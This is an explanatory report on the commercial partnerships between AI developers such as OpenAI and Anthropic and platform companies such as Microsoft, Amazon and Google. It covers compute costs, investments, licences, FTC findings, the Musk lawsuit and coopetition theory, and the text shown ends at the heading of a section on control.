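# Partnerships between AI developers and large platform companies: control, dependence, safety responsibility and release decisions

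## The companies, what they exchange, and the main deals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are AI developers, meaning they train large AI models and sell access to them. Both rely for money, computing power and customers on much bigger platform companies, which control cloud computing, devices or widely used software. The most important here are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build AI models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, France and the European Union began looking into these alliances between late 2023 and early 2024 because they were concerned about market power. The contracts also affect AI safety, because they influence who decides what a developer builds, who is responsible for the safety of a model that two companies sell, and when that model reaches the public.

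### Foundation models and the need for compute

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and then uses in many products, often through several companies. One OpenAI model can answer questions in ChatGPT, draft documents in Microsoft's office software and handle customer queries for a bank. The model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which are random when training starts. The developer's computers have the model predict what comes next in a piece of text, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, so a right to the weights is among the most valuable things a developer can grant.

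As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips working together in one data centre would take about 17 days. Running the finished model, called inference, takes fewer operations, about two per weight for each token, but the developer has to run it for every answer to every user. Compute here means the chips and data-centre capacity used for both training and inference.

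Few companies own compute on this scale. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, describes the supply chain. Unlike ordinary processors, AI chips are optimised for huge numbers of parallel calculations. Nvidia sells the best-known kind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed their own, but as of January 2025 customers could only rent these through the designer's cloud service. Software narrows the choice further, since programs written for one company's chips may not work on another's. Nvidia's widely used CUDA platform, for instance, works only with Nvidia chips.

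Developers have since found other suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which the chip designer Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash rent for chips that an Anthropic subsidiary leases. Anthropic also plans to build its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

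### How OpenAI came to need a cloud partner

The cost of compute pushed OpenAI towards large platform companies in its early years, according to internal emails and slides that became exhibits in a lawsuit and that the technology news site GeekWire examined. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. By August 2016 it was running its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. It then moved to Microsoft. Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, described Microsoft's offer as a $50 million donation of compute over three years.

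A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system for the computer game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", and OpenAI contracted with Google for the project. Gifts and discounts could no longer cover the computing OpenAI needed. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

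Microsoft's reasons were commercial. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to Nadella that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would gain more from cloud revenue than from the capped return on its shares. In court in 2026, Nadella rejected the description of Microsoft's funding as charity and said the company had given OpenAI early discounts in the expectation of promotional benefits, the business news site Quartz reported.

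The sums have grown by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 58% of its revenue, according to Sean's (2026) calculation in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

### What the partners exchange

Platform companies have invested in developers by buying shares, making loans that convert into shares, and promising money that depends on later results. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to its quarterly report as cited in *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). Part of the money went into convertible notes and part into nonvoting preferred shares. Amazon carried the holding on its books at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

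*Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, contingent on performance milestones. Rijo found that the contracts Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The money gives Anthropic a reason to sell more, and sooner, but outsiders cannot judge how strong that reason is because Anthropic blacked out the targets.

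Some platform companies also invest in rivals of their original partners. Amazon, long associated with Anthropic, agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, as part of a $110 billion round announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In November 2025, Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion, a figure that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* attributes to Anthropic.

**Compute.** The developer usually promises to spend a minimum amount on the partner's cloud over several years. Under a "true-up" in its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. For its part, the cloud company must first build and deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered.

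FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for deals that required a developer to spend a large part of its partner's investment on that partner's cloud. The partner gets much of its cash back as revenue and keeps the shares. The term fitted the deals of 2023 and 2024 well. It fits less well now because Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, about six times what Amazon has invested, and has to get most of that money from customers and other investors.

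The three big clouds are also no longer the only large sellers of compute. By Sean's count, Anthropic's minimum commitments to them make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure it has signed for. According to the ledger in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), OpenAI's contract with Oracle, at about $300 billion, is larger than its latest commitment to Microsoft.

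**Licences to models.** A licence lets the partner use the developer's technology in its own products. Microsoft has the broadest known licence. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The terms deal separately with research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models. Microsoft still has rights to the model architecture, the weights, and the code for running models and fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular use).

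Such a licence differs from hosting, in which a platform company runs a developer's model and sells it through its own cloud service while the developer keeps the technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude in this way. Outsiders cannot always tell the two arrangements apart. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied gave cloud companies access to intellectual property "to varying degrees", but the summary of findings does not list the degree of access for each company.

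**Sales channels.** Large organisations often buy software through a cloud provider that they already have a contract with and have reviewed for security. Selling through that provider gives a young developer access to customers it would take years to reach alone. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. The platform company also earns revenue. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) found in Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. As part of the exchange, one partner may pay the other a fixed percentage of sales, called a revenue share.

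**Information** is the least visible part of the exchange. According to FTC staff, the cloud companies could obtain data on the performance of the developer's models, its finances, its future infrastructure needs, and customers' usage. Some terms allowed each side to place engineers inside the other company, and some had the two sides work together on chips suited to the developer's models. Staff warned that a cloud company "may be able to use this information" for products that compete with its partner's, but did not report that any company had done so.

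### The main partnerships in December 2026

The table lists five partnerships. The spending column shows what each developer has promised to pay the platform company. Anthropic's figures are contractual minimums.

| Partnership | Investment by the platform company | Spending commitment by the developer | Rights to the developer's models | Rival models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion reported by January 2025; stake of roughly 27% in October 2025 | A further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Licence to models and products through 2032 | Microsoft's in-house frontier models | FTC; OpenAI |
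| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Hosts and sells Claude | Amazon's Nova models | EconoTimes; Sean |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40 billion committed, subject to milestones | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Hosts and sells Claude | Google's Gemini models | Liyanage; Sean |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion announced in February 2026 | About $138 billion | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud | Amazon's Nova models | OpenAI; AIStockWire |
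| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Hosts and sells Claude | Microsoft's in-house frontier models | AllMind; Sean |

The figures for Anthropic are better documented than those for OpenAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. To do so, it had to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that discloses its main commitments. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from an amended version of that document. OpenAI also filed for a public offering, in June 2026, but confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI* reported. Information about its contracts comes from company announcements and its suppliers. The $138 billion for Amazon and OpenAI is the least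 certain figure in the table. It is the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for Amazon across both developers, minus Anthropic's $110 billion, and AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits.

Companies can report different values for the same deal. Cape Fear Advisors compared Amazon's and Anthropic's accounts and found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on a day when Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Alphabet's 2026 filings refer to "a private company" without naming Anthropic. Commitments also change quickly. The cloud commitment was $30 billion when Microsoft and Anthropic announced their deal in November 2025, and a year later the minimum in Anthropic's filing was 50% higher.

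The platform companies' rival models, listed in their own column, set these deals apart from ordinary supply contracts. Microsoft, the newest entrant, presented its own frontier models in June 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). In China, Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models, has also invested in Moonshot AI, the developer of the competing Kimi models.

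### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreements

Microsoft and OpenAI have the longest partnership of the five, and they have rewritten its terms repeatedly. The first three entries below are based mainly on the court exhibits, and the last two on the companies' joint announcements.

- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence.
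- **March 2021:** Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more, which it does not disclose until January 2023.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft invests $10 billion, two months after the launch of ChatGPT.
- **October 2025:** Microsoft accepts OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, takes a stake of roughly 27%, and gives up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.
- **April 2026:** Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive, OpenAI gains the right to sell all its products on any cloud, and a total cap applies to the revenue share it pays Microsoft through 2030.

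Until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) summarised in a post, the revenue share does not depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Neither company has published the full contract. The October and April announcements list only points that both companies chose to make public, so if a term is missing from them, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

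### Evidence from the FTC and from Musk v. OpenAI

Announcements tell outsiders what the partners want known. Two bodies of evidence go further, because the companies did not produce them by choice.

The FTC staff report of January 2025 is the more systematic. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to answer questions even when it is not enforcing a law against them. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet. It asked for the agreements and the strategic reasons behind them, the companies' own analyses of competition, information on the supply of inputs such as chips, and what the companies had told other governments. It also asked about the agreements' practical effects, including decisions about product releases, oversight rights and regular meetings. The five companies supplied material through September 2024, and staff added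 public information up to January 2025.

Staff therefore read contracts that nobody outside the companies had seen, so their claims that a kind of term existed are strong. Because the law protects trade secrets, they aggregated or anonymised much of what they found, and readers often can't tell which cloud company held a particular right. Staff also cautioned that a given term may not apply to every partnership. The report gives the views of staff, not of the Commission, and includes no formal economic analysis or assessment of whether anyone broke the law. It is also old for this industry. It covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. At that time Amazon had reportedly invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon's investment in OpenAI, Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, and the two most recent rewrites of the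 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI all came later.

The second body of evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, alleged that they had abandoned the nonprofit purpose for which he had given the money. He named Microsoft as a co-defendant for allegedly helping them. Quartz reported that four claims went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

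The case was dismissed because the claims were brought too late. The dismissal did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise or whether Microsoft had helped them, so neither side can cite it as a finding on how the partnership worked. The case is valuable for its documents. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them, including emails, text messages, slide decks and sworn depositions. They record what executives told one another while making decisions, which regulators' summaries seldom show. Contracts don't show it either, because a company may never use a veto it holds, or may influence a decision informally without any right to do so.

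The exhibits are nonetheless a partial record. Musk's side selected them to support his claims, and some prices and names are redacted. They concern one partnership, mostly before 2025, and reveal little about Amazon, Google or Anthropic. Testimony also has weaknesses. In recorded evidence played at the trial, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put the company's total revenue from the OpenAI relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. Microsoft's filing for the quarter to September 2026 shows more than that from OpenAI in three months. Rapid growth may explain much of the gap, and different ways of counting may explain the rest. Audited accounts and securities filings are safer sources for amounts of money, while the court record is most useful for motives, pressure and the order of events.

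## Cooperating with a rival

Microsoft is both a partner and a rival of OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are of Anthropic. Business scholars call this coopetition, when two firms create value together while competing. A platform company can use what it learns from a developer to improve its own model, and once that model is good enough, it may no longer need the developer.

### What coopetition means

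The word "co-opetition" became popular through a 1996 book by the economists Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff. In *Co‐opetition*, Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997) explained the idea with a pie. A company needs customers, suppliers and sometimes rivals to make the pie bigger, and it competes with them over the slices. Their example is *The State*, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, that was losing readers to *USA Today*. Its Sunday edition needed 50% more printing capacity than its weekday edition, so some of its presses stood idle most of the week. *USA Today* had no weekend edition, so *The State* began printing it on the idle presses. The two papers continued to compete for readers and advertisers.

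The book calls another firm your competitor if customers value your product less once they have the other firm's product, and your "complementor" if they value it more. One firm can be both. OpenAI's models make Microsoft's cloud more attractive to a bank that wants an AI service, but they also make Microsoft's own models less attractive to that bank.

In *Cooperation and competition in relationships between competitors in business networks*, Bengtsson and Kock (1999) studied rival manufacturers in the rack-and-pinion and lining industries. They found that a firm can, at the same time, compete with some rivals, cooperate with others, merely coexist with others, and both compete and cooperate with the rest. In a second article, in 2000, they reserved the word coopetition for pairs of firms that cooperate in some activities and compete in others. They proposed that rivals tend to cooperate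 in activities far from the customer, such as research, and compete in activities close to the customer.

The AI partnerships only partly fit that proposal. Joint work on chips and data centres takes place far from the customer, but hosting takes place close to the customer. A business using Amazon's Bedrock service can choose Claude or one of Amazon's own models from the same menu. Amazon controls that menu and earns money from either choice, though not necessarily the same amount.

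### Supply contracts, joint ventures, mergers and collusion

In an ordinary supply contract, neither side tries to compete with the other. Microsoft's first arrangement with OpenAI was close to this, and Microsoft's executives did not like it. In early 2018 Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used for AI), according to an email that GeekWire examined. The 2019 agreement kept the supply of compute and added a commercial licence that let Microsoft sell what OpenAI had made.

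A joint venture is a separate company that the partners own together. General Motors and Toyota, for example, opened a jointly owned car plant in California in 1984. A joint venture between rivals is one form of coopetition. None of the five main AI partnerships works through a joint venture.

A merger puts both products under one owner, who can then end their rivalry. FTC staff found that some of the companies they studied had recognised internally that a cloud company might acquire its partner, while others were less receptive to the idea.

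Collusion is an agreement between rivals to compete less, for instance by fixing prices or dividing up customers. It gives the firms a larger share of the value without creating more of it. People do not always agree on where acceptable cooperation ends. *Competition and Cooperation*, a research review, argues that judgements of legitimacy depend on which theory of competition has influenced a person or society. Exchanges of information are especially hard to judge from outside. Suppose a cloud company sees how much its partner earns from each type of customer. It would be competing, perhaps unfairly, if it used the figures to undercut the partner, but the two companies would be colluding if they both used such figures to stay away from each other's customers. FTC staff described the flow of information but made no finding that it was used in either way.

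### The learning race

The theory of the learning race comes from research on alliances between manufacturers. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, analysed nine international alliances. A firm may enter an alliance to use its partner's skills or to absorb them. Hamel found that partners differ in how well they absorb skills, which changes their relative bargaining power. He therefore doubted that a long and stable alliance is a successful one, since a partner that has learned everything it came for may be content to leave. He also thought that process might matter more than structure in deciding who learns. On that view, an engineer's daily access to a partner's team can matter more than a clause about joint governance.

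Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, divided the gains from an alliance into two kinds. Common benefits come from the joint work, such as the money Amazon and Anthropic both earn when a customer buys Claude through Amazon. Private benefits come from taking a skill learned in the alliance and using it elsewhere, as Amazon would if it applied what it learned from Anthropic to its own models. Khanna and colleagues found that an alliance is most competitive when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common benefits.

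A firm's private benefits depend on how much business it has outside the alliance. Microsoft can put a good model of its own into office software, a search engine, an operating system and the programming site GitHub. A developer that learns some of Microsoft's skill at running data centres has fewer other businesses to use it in. The theory therefore predicts that the platform company will usually have more to gain than the developer from learning and then leaving.

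Such a race can damage the joint work before either partner leaves. Kapmeier's *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* simulates two research companies that want 30 patents, 15 for each. When neither has private goals, they get the patents in about 25 weeks, and trust stays constant. Kapmeier reasons that if a company cares only about its private goals, its scientists will stop sharing once they know enough, and the partner's managers will notice, trust it less and withdraw their own scientists.

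A simple example shows when a platform company would move. Suppose it earns 10 a year from products that run on a partner's model and pays the partner 4, so it keeps 6. With its own, weaker model the same products would earn 8 and cost 3, and it would keep 5. It stays with the partner. But its engineers keep improving their model, and once the products would earn more than 9, the company keeps more than 6 by moving the work in-house. In general it gains by switching when

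own revenue − own cost > revenue with the partner's model − payment to the partner.

At that point the company's model is still worse than the partner's, since it earns a little over 9 compared with the partner's 10. It only has to be good enough that the saving outweighs the lost revenue.

The developer can earn less even if the platform company never leaves. Suppose the in-house model improves until it would earn 9.5. The platform company could now keep 6.5 without the developer, so the developer has to cut its price from 4 to 3.5 to keep the business. This is the change in bargaining power that Hamel described. A shareholding in the developer reduces the platform company's incentive to switch. Suppose it owns 27% of the developer, about as much as Microsoft owned of OpenAI in October 2025. If the developer makes a profit of 2 on the payment of 4, the platform company's share is 0.54, so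 its own model would have to earn more than 9.54 before switching left it better off. The one-off cost of training the model would raise that threshold further.

### Why a firm might share anyway

The theory does not make clear why a firm would enter a learning race it expects to lose. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020) start from this objection in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, and note that many firms form alliances to learn but few seem to intend a race. Their model has two firms, F and A. Sharing knowledge costs each firm I/2. If both share, they can finish a project worth V together or they can part. If they part, F gets π_F and A gets π_A from what each has learned. No contract can force them to share or to stay.

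Suppose they divide equally whatever the project is worth beyond those two outside options. Then A receives

π_A + ½(V − π_F − π_A) = ½(V + π_A − π_F),

and A will share only if this is more than its cost of I/2, that is, if V + π_A − π_F > I. The more F could do with A's knowledge alone, the less willing A is to hand it over. Let V be 20, I be 10, π_A be 0 and π_F be 12. A would get 4 for a cost of 5, so it refuses, and a project that would have left the two firms 10 better off never happens. Now suppose F can credibly limit what it takes away, so that π_F falls to 4. A gets 8 and F gets 12, which leaves them 3 and 7 after costs. F is better off for having learned less.

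Arora and colleagues use this reasoning to explain some behaviour that would look odd if every alliance were a race. Toyota taught its production methods to General Motors, a competitor. Intel, Toyota and Cisco appear to have set up internal barriers that limit what they can learn from partners. A company that can't be sure its partner will show such restraint holds back. Nypro, which made moulds for disposable contact lenses with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, resisted merging the two engineering teams more closely. Its managers feared that Vistakon would learn trade secrets, develop another way of making lenses, and push Nypro's prices down in later contracts.

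A cloud company could do the equivalent by keeping the engineers who see a partner's methods separate from the team that trains its own models. Having several partners also affects how willing each one is to share, and Microsoft now has both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic could finish work that OpenAI had started, OpenAI would have less reason to share, because Microsoft could more easily take its knowledge and end the partnership. But if the two developers know much the same things, Microsoft gains little by taking knowledge from both, and sharing becomes safer for each of them. It is unclear from the model which effect is stronger in this case.

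### How knowledge passes between AI partners

The documents that the companies gave the FTC contain the nearest thing to an admission of a learning race. One cloud company, whose name FTC staff withheld, wrote that its partnerships would "serve as a bridge until our own model is competitive". The documents also contain the opposite plan, which was to rely on a partner instead of catching up with it. Executives at a cloud company, possibly the same one at a different time, agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer.

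**Methods and specifications.** A company that holds the weights can run a finished model, but to make the next one it needs to know how the developer chose the data, arranged the training and fixed what went wrong. FTC staff found that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to leading models' specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two might share (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). A cloud company also wrote that working with its partner would teach it the "art" of refining models sooner than waiting for its own models to mature. Another internal document included a warning that cloud companies might end up "cloning" their partners' research.

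**Embedded engineers** pass on what nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and how the team decided what to try next. One of the companies called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. In at least one partnership, such employees could spend most of their time working with the other company. Satya Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. In future Microsoft is entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees, so its access grows as OpenAI does. A right to place people does not show how many Microsoft has placed, or what they were allowed to see.

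**Customer and revenue data** help a platform company decide what to build. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and in at least one case the contract required the partner to supply financial and performance information. At least one cloud company also tracked how often customers used its own models compared with the outside developers' models it hosted, and made business decisions on that basis. A cloud company can collect usage figures on any developer whose models it hosts, even without a special partnership. A partner's plans for future capacity help a cloud company decide which chips to design and where to put data centres, and one company described its partner as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure.

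**Training on a partner's outputs.** A company can send a strong model a very large number of questions, record the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. This is called distillation, and it is a cheap source of good training data. FTC evidence shows that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them, expecting this to "accelerate our development efforts". The evidence doesn't establish how much the company's models improved. Companies can also get outputs without a partnership. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* (2026) reports that when a lawyer asked Musk at the trial whether his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, he answered "Partly". A partner probably gains more from methods and people, which an outsider can't get by paying for access to a model.

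Developers also gain knowledge from their cloud partners. They met them regularly to fix faults that were blocking their work. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products, since cloud companies hold a great deal of text, audio and video that outsiders can't collect. In chip design both companies benefit, because the developer tests the cloud company's chips and gets hardware that suits its models better.

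### Microsoft's in-house models

Microsoft had a clear motive to catch up. In an internal email of April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT launched, Nadella worried that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft and leave Microsoft as "the next IBM", The Next Web reported. When IBM built its personal computer in the early 1980s, it got the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft then supplied the same system to other manufacturers and became more powerful than IBM. By analogy, OpenAI would own the part that customers cared about, and Microsoft would only supply the computers.

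Musk's lawyer showed the jury the email to argue that Microsoft's motives had been commercial from the start. Nadella replied that the partnership benefited both sides. The email does show that Nadella saw the danger of relying on OpenAI while he was still deepening the relationship, since Microsoft's largest investment came nine months later. It is not enough to prove The Next Web's claim that a whole corporate strategy of independence began with it. Others at Microsoft had worried earlier. In a deposition that GeekWire reviewed, Nadella said that Bill Gates wanted the company "to just do our own" in 2019. Nadella and Scott went ahead with OpenAI because they thought its research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

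The October 2025 agreement lifted the limits Microsoft had accepted on building AGI by itself. In June 2026, Microsoft presented seven models under the name MAI. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It uses about 35 billion of its weights at a time, according to Sweezy. Microsoft said it trained the model from scratch on licensed data, without refining it on the outputs of OpenAI's or anyone else's models.

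The following month, Microsoft began replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models with its own in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot to save money (Sunil, 2026, *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook*), though only for some features (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). By October, Microsoft's Copilot assistant was sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarising a report in The Information, traces this to the summer of 2025, when the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic to improve Copilot, an idea he recalled as "heresy" at the time.

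Microsoft announced seven more models in November 2026, in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). One of them, the programming model MAI-Code-2, has 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 40% of the cost, by Microsoft's account in gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026). Microsoft chose this comparison itself. If revenue were proportional to performance, revenue in the earlier example would fall from 10 to 9.8, and the payment would fall from 4 to 1.6. Microsoft would keep 8.2 by using its own model and 6 by using its partner's, so it would be well past the point where switching is profitable. But revenue might fall further, because a customer with very hard programming problems might pay a lot for the last 2% of performance.

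Each task has its own switching point. Sorting an inbox needs a less capable model than rebuilding a large program, so easy, high-volume work should move in-house first and the hardest work last. Microsoft's division of tasks among three suppliers and its emphasis on cost both seem to fit this pattern.

Sweezy writes that OpenAI "effectively helped train its biggest rival", but the public evidence for this is circumstantial. Microsoft had the licence, the right to embed staff and a motive, and it then produced competitive models. By its own account, Microsoft did not distil OpenAI's models to make MAI-Thinking-1, though its engineers could still have used methods they had seen. Microsoft also had other sources of knowledge. In March 2024 it made a deal with the developer Inflection, whose chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, came to run Microsoft AI. It also builds on published models. Dotson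 (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft based Decision-1.1, a model for quick choices such as routing and classifying requests, on Google's Gemma 4. Microsoft has become less reliant on OpenAI, as the theory of the learning race predicts, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much the partnership contributed to this.

### The Windsurf dispute

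In the spring of 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, a company whose program used AI models to write and change software. Microsoft sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and its licence gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property. In June, before the purchase was complete, people familiar with the talks told reporters that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's technology, and that OpenAI and Microsoft were at odds over it.

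OpenAI's exclusive period for completing the purchase expired in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

A licence that extends to whatever a developer acquires makes acquisitions less attractive to the developer. Suppose a company is worth 4 to OpenAI if only OpenAI has its technology, and 2.5 if Microsoft can also use it in a rival product. At a price of 3, OpenAI should buy in the first case but not in the second. The licence can also put off sellers who don't want their work to go to a competitor. A partner can therefore influence what a developer builds without voting on an acquisition or objecting to it.

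It is unclear how much the licence contributed to the collapse. Accounts of the dispute rely mainly on unnamed people, some of whom may have had an interest in blaming Microsoft, and neither company has published the full contract. OpenAI later won an explicit exception for consumer hardware, which the October 2025 terms exclude from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

### Apple and Google's Gemini

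Apple's licence from Google is a useful comparison because neither side is a young company that needs money or compute. The two have competed in smartphones since 2008, Apple with the iPhone and Google with Android. They have cooperated for about as long, with Google paying to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

Apple first looked to OpenAI for help, and in June 2024 the two companies announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into its products, including its voice assistant, Siri. Apple kept developing its own models, but in March 2025 it delayed a more capable Siri. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own foundation models on Gemini. Earlier press reports had put the price at about $1 billion a year. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable basis for its models.

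In terms of the earlier example, Apple's own model earned too little, so Apple paid Google, a rival. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. If so, Google sees much less of what users do than a cloud company sees when it hosts a developer's model. Apple gets a strong model to build on, and it can use anything it learns on hundreds of millions of devices. By the reasoning of Khanna and colleagues, Apple has the larger private benefits here, although Google is also a strong partner and can decline to renew. The companies did not specify in the announcement whether Apple may train other models on Gemini's outputs, which would matter a good deal in a learning race.

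A company can also move from building models to buying them. Apple licensed a competitor's model after its own had fallen behind, whereas Microsoft moved some work in-house as its models improved. A company's competitive position depends on how fast the best models improve as well as on how fast the company itself learns.

### The case that both sides gain

The companies say that sharing of this kind benefits both partners. Nadella told the jury that OpenAI received $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud services, and kept the right to sell its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive licence. Microsoft received know-how, the licence and a financial return. He said that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. If he is right, Microsoft would not have invested the same amount without it.

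There is evidence for some of the technical gains. A participant in one partnership estimated that designing chips together had given the cloud company more performance for its money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that work on Microsoft's chips and systems would make OpenAI's models more capable and "cheaper for our customers". Both are interested parties, but it is plausible that joint design produces these gains, because a chip designer needs to know how the largest users will run their models, and those users want chips that suit them.

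Brandenburger and Nalebuff's *The Rules of Co-opetition* advises companies to first ask what each side would do if they did not cooperate. In 2019, OpenAI could have looked for another cloud company, and it had already used Amazon and Google. Microsoft could have followed Gates's advice and relied on its own researchers, though Scott thought at the time that they were well behind Google's. Refusing to share would not have protected either company from competition, because the other could have found a different partner or built the missing part itself.

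A partnership can benefit both sides and still be a learning race. In the worked example, the platform company keeps 6 a year, compared with 5 if it used its own model, and the developer receives 4 that it would otherwise have to find elsewhere. Both gain every year until the in-house model passes 9. So Nadella could truthfully tell the jury that the partnership was good for both companies and also have meant what he wrote about IBM. Customers may benefit too, since a platform company with a usable model of its own can bargain for lower prices and has one more product to sell. The main risk falls on the developer, which has to keep its models far enough ahead to be worth the difference in price.

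## Control: who can decide what the developer does

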